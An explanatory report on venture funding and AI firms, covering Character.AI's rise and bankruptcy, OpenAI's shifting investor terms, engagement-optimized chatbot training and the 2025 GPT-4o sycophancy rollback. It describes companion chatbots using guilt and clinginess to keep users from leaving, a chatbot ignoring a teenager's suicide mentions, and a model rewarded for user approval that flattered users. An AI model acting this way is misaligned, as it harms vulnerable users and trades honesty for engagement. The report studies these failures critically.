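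But investors' patience can also support research. A study by Sabrina Howell and colleagues, cited by Wansley and Weinstein, found that venture-backed companies' patents are more original than other companies' and are cited more often by later patents. Venture firms presumably look for inventive companies, so their money may not be the cause. According to research that Barrot summarizes, venture firms that have stuck with struggling companies tend to back more innovative ones. Companies owned by corporate investors patent more than those owned by ordinary venture firms, which the researchers attribute to corporations' greater tolerance of early failure. So venture firms may be more patient than banks but less patient than large technology companies that invest.

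### Share terms in two court cases

The hypothesis that share terms push companies to take risks or go public rests mainly on argument. Apart from their model, Broughman and Wansley rely on disputes that went to court, which are unlikely to be typical. Two of these disputes show the effects that liquidation preferences can have.

Trados made translation software and earned a record quarterly profit of $1.1m at the end of 2004. Its new chief executive wanted $4m to expand into a related market, but the venture investors on the board weren't interested. One of them, a partner at Sequoia, told colleagues that he wasn't spending much time on the company and wanted a sale as soon as practicable. Trados was likely to sell for only about $60m, and the investors' liquidation preferences came to $57.9m. That left the managers little reason to help with a sale, so the board promised them a separate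 cut of the price. When Trados sold for $60m, the managers got $7.8m and the preferred shareholders got $52.2m. Common shareholders got nothing for their shares.

One of Trados's common shareholders sued, and in 2013 a Delaware judge found that the venture directors had a conflict of interest. The judge still ruled that the deal was fair, because Trados had no realistic chance of growing enough for the common shares to be worth anything.

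Investors in Good Technology, which made security software for mobile phones, at first refused to sell the company. In March 2015 it turned down an $825m offer because its board expected a listing to value it at $1bn or more. Poor results then delayed the listing, and the company was running short of cash, with a large debt due the following year. One venture director still said he wouldn't accept less than $1.5bn. In September, the company sold to BlackBerry for $425m, of which common shareholders got only $40m. They sued, and the case settled for $52m before trial.

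Investors held liquidation preferences in both Trados and Good Technology, yet they pressed for a quick sale of Trados and held out for a bigger exit from Good Technology. The preferences help explain who got the money, but a fund's need for very large successes better explains why the investors acted differently. Trados was profitable but would never be big enough to matter to its investors, so they wanted to stop spending time on it. Good Technology still had a chance of a billion-dollar listing, so its investors kept waiting.

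## Character.AI, a companion chatbot funded by a conventional venture round

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with characters generated by a language model, such as anime heroes and make-believe therapists. Its venture investors seem to have sold at a profit before the business failed, as Benchmark did with WeWork. Millions of its users were teenagers, and several families blamed it for a child's death or self-harm. If venture funding leads AI companies to put engagement ahead of safety, Character.AI should show signs of it.

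### From Google to a $1bn valuation

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google built but at first kept from the public. They founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021 and opened the website in September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150m round that valued the company at $1bn (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). The company launched a mobile app and a $9.99 monthly subscription in May.

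The company had nothing to sell when it raised that money, so usage was its main evidence of value. It told the press that active users spent about two hours a day with its characters. In *Generative AI's Act Two* (2023), Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of Sequoia, another venture firm, wrote that only 14% of a typical generative AI app's monthly users used it on a given day, and called Character.AI a notable exception.

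Later figures suggest that most people used it far less. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against the company and its founders, cites press and industry estimates from 2025 of more than 20 million monthly users and 2 billion minutes of chatting a month. That is about 100 minutes per user per month, or a little over three minutes a day. The estimates come from different sources, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap, so the two-hour figure probably described a minority of heavy users.

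### Who was paid, and when

In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's models and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and some of their researchers. Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google, published those terms but gave no price. Character.AI remained a separate company under new management until it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction that followed and would take over the brand, the app and the models, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) traces the buyer to Octave Fund I, a venture fund. The sale still needed a judge's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

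The sums paid in 2024 are much less certain than those from the auction:

| Payment | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google's total payment, 2024 | About $2.7bn | Press reports |
| Price of investors' shares, 2024 | About $88 each, or 2.5 times the 2023 price | The Information, a technology news site |
| Shazeer's own proceeds, 2024 | $750m–$1bn | Press estimates, assuming a stake of 30–40% |
| Winning bid for the platform, 2026 | Over $32m in cash and other consideration | Company statement |
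| Disney's licence to some of the technology, 2026 | $20m | Company statement |

The winning bid included $24.7m in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Shazeer may have received more than the press estimated, since the Kentucky Attorney General describes him as a majority shareholder.

If the $150m bought 15% of the company and the reported share price is right, investors in the 2023 round got back about $375m in less than a year and a half, a return of roughly 90% a year. But a 2.5-fold gain is less than the $500m fund described earlier would need on its average investment, and venture investors look for larger gains because returns follow a power law.

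The investors may not have had a better option. Most of the company's value lay in a few researchers, who could leave without the board's approval. The company also needed money quickly. It spent $13.8m a month on computing in 2024, according to court filings reported by 404 Media and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At that rate, computing alone would have used up the 2023 round in eleven months.

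Uber's early investors sold to people who hoped that Uber would dominate its market, whereas Google paid for Character.AI's researchers and their models and left the users, brand and app behind. High usage had helped Character.AI raise money at a $1bn valuation, but the investors' profit didn't depend on the product ever making money. If they had kept their shares until 2026, they would have ranked behind creditors for part of about $52m, so even a full liquidation preference on the $150m couldn't have recovered all of it.

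### Popular and unprofitable

Character.AI was popular, but its revenue didn't come close to covering its computing costs. Subscriptions brought in $2.8m in their best month, and total revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3m a month. Even after the company cut its computing bill to $10m a month in 2025, that peak would have covered only about half of it.

With 20 million users, those figures come to about 50 cents in computing costs and at most 27 cents in revenue per user per month. Ignoring app store fees and discounts, $2.8m is the revenue from about 280,000 subscriptions, so perhaps 1.4% of users paid. Longer chats by free users mostly increased the losses.

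The new managers tried to cut costs by adapting other developers' publicly released models instead of building their own, and to raise revenue by adding advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. The company was still losing $8m–$9m a month by August 2026. It blamed legal costs for part of its failure, but Koebler reports that it said in its own filings that the business was unsustainable even without them.

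### The lawsuits and the company's defence

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after a long romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. According to the lawsuit, he messaged it in his last moments that he was coming home. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who died in November 2023 at age 13, sued in September 2025. *60 Minutes* reported that she had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times on the app, and that it never alerted her parents or sought help.

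Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle these and other families' cases, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, so no court has decided whether the chatbots caused either death. Both teenagers became withdrawn after they started using the app, but a lonely or depressed teenager may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Either way, the failure to respond when a child talked about suicide is a serious fault in the product.

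The company said it had "always prioritized safety for all users". Its main changes came in this order:

- **October 2024:** On the day Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a helpline, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. It also adjusted the model that minors used.
- **December 2024:** It limited minors to characters that its safety staff had reviewed.
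- **March 2025:** It gave parents a summary of how long their children spent on the app and with which characters, but not of what they discussed.
- **October 2025:** It announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November and begin checking ages.

The last of these changes restricted about a tenth of the company's American accounts while it was short of revenue. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general counted at least 2.1 million minors among 21 million American accounts. The company had also blocked pornographic chats from early on and kept the filter when users campaigned against it, whereas a company that cared only about engagement would probably have removed it.

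But a helpline pop-up is inexpensive and technically simple, and it arrived two years after the website opened. Researchers working with *60 Minutes* bypassed the later measures by entering a false age and clicking past the suicide warning to keep chatting. The timing suggests that lawsuits and regulators drove the changes more than the company's own priorities did, though it doesn't show whether managers had delayed safety work to protect growth or had just neglected it.

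Many people valued the product. Shazeer predicted in January 2023 that it would be "super super helpful" to lonely or depressed people. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of technology, 12% of American teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, though more used them for entertainment.

Some research supports Shazeer's prediction. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI co-founder) and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and it fell again each day over a week. In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a rival companion app, thirty said without being asked that it had stopped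 them from acting on or thinking about suicide. The survey relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, but it is a reason not to assume that companion chatbots harm everyone who becomes attached to them.

### Experiments on keeping people talking

Chai Research, which runs another companion app, has published the clearest account of how to train a chatbot for engagement. Robert Irvine and colleagues describe the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023):

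1. They collected past conversations and labelled the chatbot's replies automatically, using signs such as whether the user kept chatting or asked for a different reply.
2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those labels from the text.
3. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

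Chai tested this on groups of 10,000 new users a day. The best version made the average conversation up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small model even then, so most of the gain came from choosing among its replies rather than from better writing. The reward model didn't measure whether users were better off for staying, so it would score a manipulative reply as highly as a funny one if both kept the user talking.

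A later study, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, examined how chatbots responded to 1,200 goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or acted as though the user couldn't leave. Character.AI's chatbots used such tactics 26.5% of the time, compared with 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellbeing app.

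The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, who chatted with a companion and received either a neutral or a manipulative response when they said goodbye. The most effective tactics produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. In the final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or complain about it to others.

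An investor who looks only at time spent could therefore mistake manipulation for a better product, while one who tracks retention over several months might notice the damage. The study doesn't show that any company designed its app to reply this way. The replies could instead come from the human writing that language models learn from, in which people often beg each other to stay. Chai, which had openly trained for retention, had the lowest rate of the five apps where the tactics appeared, so training for engagement evidently doesn't have to produce clingy goodbyes.

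The best trial on heavy use tested ChatGPT rather than a companion app. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use it daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or freely chosen conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports that the people who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers didn't assign how long each person used it, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more. The study covered only adults and doesn't show how hours of daily role-play affect a 14-year-old.

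### What investors asked for

No public evidence shows that an investor asked Character.AI for more engagement or told it to delay safety work. The Kentucky Attorney General accuses the founders of "blitzscaling", Reid Hoffman's term for growing as fast as possible and accepting the problems that result, but the public text of the complaint mentions investors mainly to say that Shazeer raised money from them. The state redacted passages that draw on the company's confidential documents, so there may be evidence the public can't see. Because the families settled, no trial will make internal emails public in their cases.

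Asked in April 2023 why Google hadn't released LaMDA, Shazeer said that large companies weigh the risk of products that can say anything against what they might gain. He said a startup could "just move faster", and that his plan was to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". The website had opened six months before Andreessen Horowitz's round, so that firm's money can't explain the launch. The money could have helped pay for the mobile app that followed, which made the product much easier for teenagers to use.

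This fits Broughman and Wansley's argument that investors get risk-taking by choosing ambitious founders, but Shazeer's explanation doesn't depend on venture capital, because a new company has little reputation to lose whoever funds it. Google's caution didn't last, even though it had no venture investors to satisfy. It released its own LaMDA-based chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after a competitor, OpenAI, released ChatGPT.

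Events after 2024 also count against blaming investors alone. If the reported buyout covered all the venture funds, they were no longer investors when Character.AI introduced advertising, which strengthened its incentive to lengthen conversations. In August 2025 it also launched a social feed where users could share and interact with characters. By then the pressure came from a computing bill about twice its best month's revenue. But the venture round had helped create that problem by paying for a free service to grow beyond what revenue from its users could support.

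## OpenAI's investor terms, from capped profits to ordinary shares

Unlike Character.AI, which raised its money in a conventional venture round, OpenAI spent six years trying to raise the same kind of money on terms that limited investors' returns and control. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its managers had concluded that the mission would take billions of dollars for computing and salaries, which OpenAI was unlikely to raise from donations.

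### The cap on profits

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn only a limited multiple of their investment. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for the first round at 100 times, and any returns above that belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested separately that July, according to Fortune (2019).

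TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10m investment. The investor keeps up to $1bn of the proceeds, so if the stake would be worth $3bn without the cap, the nonprofit gets the other $2bn.

A cap this high changes an investor's preferences only when extreme outcomes are possible. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a safe plan that makes the stake worth $80m and a risky one with an even chance of making it worth $200m or nothing. The risky plan is worth $100m on average, so an investor who cares only about the average prefers it with or without the cap.

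If every figure is ten times larger, the safe plan yields $800m and the risky plan has an even chance of $2bn or nothing. Without a cap, the investor still prefers the risky plan, which is worth $1bn on average. With the cap, the winning outcome pays only $1bn, so the average drops to $500m and the investor prefers the safe plan.

In 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees and planned to develop new technology rather than commercial products, so the larger figures were remote. An investor who invested at a valuation of $1bn would have reached the cap only when the company was worth $100bn, or more if later rounds had diluted the stake. The cap also passed the reward for an extreme success to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company, rather than removing it.

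Later investors negotiated their caps one by one. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". A cap of eight times, for example, would matter much more to a venture fund, because the $500m fund described earlier needed 26 times its money from its best company. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double in less than four years, so it would eventually have been unlikely to limit a patient investor's returns.

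OpenAI limited investors' power as well as their profits. On paper, investors could not order a release or prevent a delay. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came before their returns. OpenAI also said it was willing to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize by merging with another organization that shared its values, even though investors would then receive nothing.

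### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Investors had no board seat and no vote. Five days later the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors gave up their seats.

Investors had few formal ways to respond. Some considered suing, according to a Reuters article cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee. But all the investors had signed agreements putting the mission ahead of their financial interests, which would have made a lawsuit hard to win.

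The investors had more influence through the employees. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' stakes at a valuation of about $86bn, roughly three times that of a sale earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the purchase, and the employees' chance to cash out, in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him.

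The board had the legal right to keep the replacement chief executive it had appointed and hire new staff. But it couldn't make anyone stay, and a mass departure would have moved OpenAI's expertise to a company with ordinary shareholders and no nonprofit in control. Even directors who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to give in.

The episode shows that investors without votes can still matter when a company's staff expect to sell shares to them. OpenAI's investors had no rights comparable to those Benchmark had used as a shareholder in Uber to help force out a chief executive, but the chief executive they wanted came back. The share sale doesn't prove that money decided the outcome, because employees may have signed out of loyalty, pressure from colleagues or anger at a board that explained very little.

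It's also unclear whether the dispute had much to do with the pace of releases. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the speed of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If so, safety was at least part of why the trust broke down.

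### Money with a deadline

The next two large rounds gave investors more power over OpenAI. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6bn at a valuation of $157bn. Investors reportedly received convertible notes, which are similar to loans but turn into shares when an agreed event occurs. Here the event was OpenAI becoming a for-profit company without profit caps within two years. Press accounts differed on what would happen if it missed the deadline. According to some, investors could ask for their money back, and according to others, the investment would become debt. Either way, OpenAI would owe money that it had hoped to keep in return for shares.

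SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a much larger investment of up to $40bn, at a valuation of $300bn. It planned to supply $30bn itself and find other investors for the rest. The first $10bn was due in April and the remaining $30bn around the end of the year, but the second payment would shrink to $10bn if OpenAI hadn't restructured in time.

| Agreement | Sum | Valuation | Deadline to restructure | If OpenAI missed it |
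|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | $6.6bn | $157bn | October 2026 | Investors reclaim the money or it becomes debt |
| SoftBank-led investment, March 2025 | Up to $40bn | $300bn | 31 December 2025 | The total falls to $20bn |

Missing both deadlines would have put $26.6bn at risk. OpenAI spent $34bn in 2025 and took in $13bn, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). At that rate, the $26.6bn would have covered OpenAI's shortfall for about 15 months.

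SoftBank's second payment was a tranche in the sense described earlier, but its main known condition was a legal reorganization, not a product launch or a user target. One term did depend on commercial results. Reuters reported in 2024 that Thrive could invest up to another $1bn the following year, still at the $157bn valuation, if OpenAI met a revenue target. Yet this option mainly benefited Thrive, because a company growing fast enough to meet the target could probably sell its shares to someone else at a higher price, as OpenAI did to SoftBank within six months.

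The deadlines probably influenced OpenAI's structure. In December 2024, less than three months after the first of these rounds, OpenAI proposed to let the for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. But OpenAI had its own reasons to want ordinary shares, which are easier to sell to new investors and to list on a stock exchange, so its managers may have already wanted the change when they accepted the deadlines.

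Although investors could set a deadline for OpenAI's restructuring, they could not dictate the outcome. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began reviewing the plan a week after the October 2024 funding round. After discussions with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. SoftBank still paid its last $22.5bn that December. Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that the restructuring also released money from Thrive and other venture firms. Investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that appointed the board, as long as the caps on their profits were removed.

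### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake, then worth about $130bn. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

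All shareholders now own the same type of stock and share proportionally in any increase in value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This equal treatment covers financial rights but not voting rights. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) refers to a special Class N stock that gives the foundation sole power to appoint the company's directors.

Proportional shares lack the flat payoff range that lets holders of preferred stock gamble at other people's expense. But removing the caps makes the largest gambles attractive again. In the example of the $10m stake, the investor would prefer an even chance of $2bn or nothing to a certain $800m.

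The foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain notes. If votes follow ownership, removing a director at the time of the restructuring would have taken about 90% of the shares outside the foundation, so Microsoft alone could have blocked it. These shareholders also can't choose the replacements. This lets investors threaten a director with removal, but falls well short of control of the board.

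The foundation's share will shrink as the company sells new stock. OpenAI raised $122bn in early 2026 at a valuation of $852bn. If that valuation includes the new money, the round alone would have cut the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%.

### The foundation's warrant

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It would receive the shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The foundation's stake implies a $500bn valuation, so the company would have to be worth more than $5tn even if it never issued another share. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares the foundation would receive.

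Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the foundation to favour speed when caution would serve the public better, and could influence its decisions about releasing models. The warrant rewards risk, since it pays nothing below the threshold and more the further the price rises above it. Its effect on speed is less obvious, because OpenAI's description ties the payment to the share price at the end of the 15 years. Releasing a product a few months sooner would increase the payment only if it made the company more valuable in 2040. The old structure also gave the nonprofit a reason to want extreme success, because it owned everything above the caps.

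The foundation's 26% stake seems to create a more immediate conflict of interest. If delaying a release lowered the company's valuation, the foundation would have less to spend on its charitable work, including the $25bn it has committed to health and to protecting society from AI's risks.

### Conditions from Delaware and California

Jennings and Bonta didn't approve the restructuring so much as agree not to oppose it. In return, OpenAI accepted a series of conditions, several of which bear directly on when it can release a model. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California agreement include these:

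- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board. A second foundation director had to leave that board within a year.
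- The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or change its mission, and the foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to either.

The committee has a power that no OpenAI investor has. But the rule about considering only the mission is narrower than the old Charter obligation, which covered everything the company did. The rule would probably not apply to a decision to carry advertising or encourage longer conversations, unless the directors treated it as a safety issue. However, the California agreement separately commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

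### The critics' case

Many critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so largely the same people supervised and ran the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal is a counterexample, though its quick reversal helps explain his scepticism.

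Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than the December 2024 proposal but worse than the original structure. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it, so it can no longer choose to keep such a system off the market. The campaigners also point out that a part-time committee can't supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

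Others argue that the nonprofit sold its rights too cheaply. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz contends that the nonprofit already held most of the claims on OpenAI's future profits. He thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over 50% of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

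Whether that is right depends on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously valuable. Reuters reported in 2023 that the nonprofit held about 2% of the old company, in addition to everything above the caps. Let C be the most that the caps allowed everyone to receive in total, and V the amount that OpenAI eventually earns for its owners. If V is greater than C, the old structure would have given the nonprofit 2% of C plus everything above it. Ignoring dilution and the warrant, the new one gives it 26% of V. The two are equal when:

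0.02 × C + (V − C) = 0.26 × V

This gives V = 1.32 × C. The nonprofit does better under the new terms unless OpenAI ends up worth over 32% more than the caps would have paid out. OpenAI never disclosed that total payout, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is $1tn or $10tn. People who think AGI will create almost unlimited wealth have good reason to call the exchange terrible, while those who expect OpenAI to become just a very large company can reasonably see 26% as a big improvement on 2%.

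### The financing by December 2026

OpenAI has needed far more money since the restructuring. Zhang's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026) reports an operating loss of $9.3bn in the first quarter of 2026 and $12.3bn in the second. The loss reached about $13.5bn in the third quarter, including staff pay in shares. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45bn in cash over the year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40bn in 2027.

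In September 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn. Investors were reluctant, and it cut the target to $20bn at $1.25tn. By the start of December it had secured about $11bn, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). CNBC had put the figure at $15bn in mid-November, so the sum is uncertain. One financial adviser said that none of their firm's wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

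Existing investors have a reason to take part even if they think the price is high. A completed round at $1.25tn would let a fund that bought at $852bn mark up its earlier shares by more than 40% before it next raises money. The expected participants include Founders Fund, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, along with SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

OpenAI doesn't seem to need this round to survive the next year. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company's finances who says it has $130bn on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the rate forecast for 2027. But Zhang reports that OpenAI has made binding commitments to buy about $665bn of computing by 2030, so it will have to raise more money from investors before long.

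*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". $1.25tn is well above the previous round's $852bn, so this isn't yet a round at a lower price. The danger is in the stock market listing, which OpenAI filed for confidentially in June 2026 and has postponed to the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25tn unless sentiment towards AI improves.

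### What the newest investors need

An investor who buys at $1.25tn and wants three times the money needs OpenAI to be worth $3.75tn, if the company issues no more shares. If later share sales dilute the investor by 10%, the required value rises to about $4.2tn. A venture fund needs a higher value still, because of its fees and carry. The $500m fund described earlier needed almost 4.4-fold growth, which would require OpenAI to reach about $5.5tn.

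Zhang judges OpenAI's valuation against a range of 10–15 times yearly revenue. At those multiples, a $3.75tn valuation would require revenue of $250bn–$375bn a year. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35bn in 2026 and $105bn in 2027. The current price is already about 12 times the 2027 forecast, so meeting that forecast might do no more than justify what the new investors are paying.

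A profit cap of 100 times their investment would make no difference to these investors, because they would reach it only if OpenAI were worth $125tn, roughly the world's annual output. A single-digit cap like the one Altman described in 2021 could still matter, since they would reach a cap of five times their investment at a valuation of $6.25tn.

The approaching listing may put more pressure on OpenAI than any term in its contracts. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in a memo to make revenue their guiding measure. But shareholders won't all want the same timetable. If OpenAI listed at $1tn, investors from the October 2024 round would still have about six times their money before dilution, while those who paid the latest price would have lost a fifth of theirs. The earlier investors can accept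 a disappointing price in order to list soon, but the newest ones would rather see OpenAI's revenue grow first.

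## ChatGPT, from counting users to counting revenue

For more than three years before Brockman told staff to put revenue first, OpenAI judged ChatGPT mainly by how many people used it and how often they came back. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, though, OpenAI's researchers cared more about whether a new system impressed people than about how many used it. Nick Turley, who had joined that summer to develop products and later ran ChatGPT, hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to count hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Some colleagues couldn't see why usage mattered, Turley recalled in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

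By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the rate at which they returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Turley's team. Staff could track daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and managers promoted the figures at company meetings, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

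OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company didn't judge success by time spent or clicks, but did watch whether people came back, as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Return rates are probably a better guide to usefulness than time spent, because someone who gets a quick answer today may return tomorrow. But someone who has become dependent on the chatbot also returns, so return rates alone don't distinguish usefulness from dependence.

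### How user approval got into GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people and agree with them far too readily. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trained each new version of the model in roughly this way:

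1. It started with a general language model and trained it on examples of good answers.
2. It gave the model prompts and had it write answers.
3. Several reward signals scored each answer, for instance on whether it was correct, safe and likely to please users.
4. It adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

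An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind about which answer is better.

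OpenAI had relied on users' preferences before. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did extremely well on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from anonymous models. Some staff warned that relying too much on these preferences could make the model unsafe.

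### Why OpenAI released the update, and why it withdrew it

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but OpenAI did not require it to pass a test for sycophancy before release. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and liked it, while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

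Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

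OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and listing "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, without singling out return rates. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the newspaper's evidence on return rates comes from unnamed employees. In both accounts, favourable numbers from users outweighed the doubts of people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour.

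ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and it began restoring an earlier version the next day. A company that cared only about return rates would have kept HH. But the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

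The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents and other families have sued OpenAI, and some accuse it of putting engagement ahead of safety.

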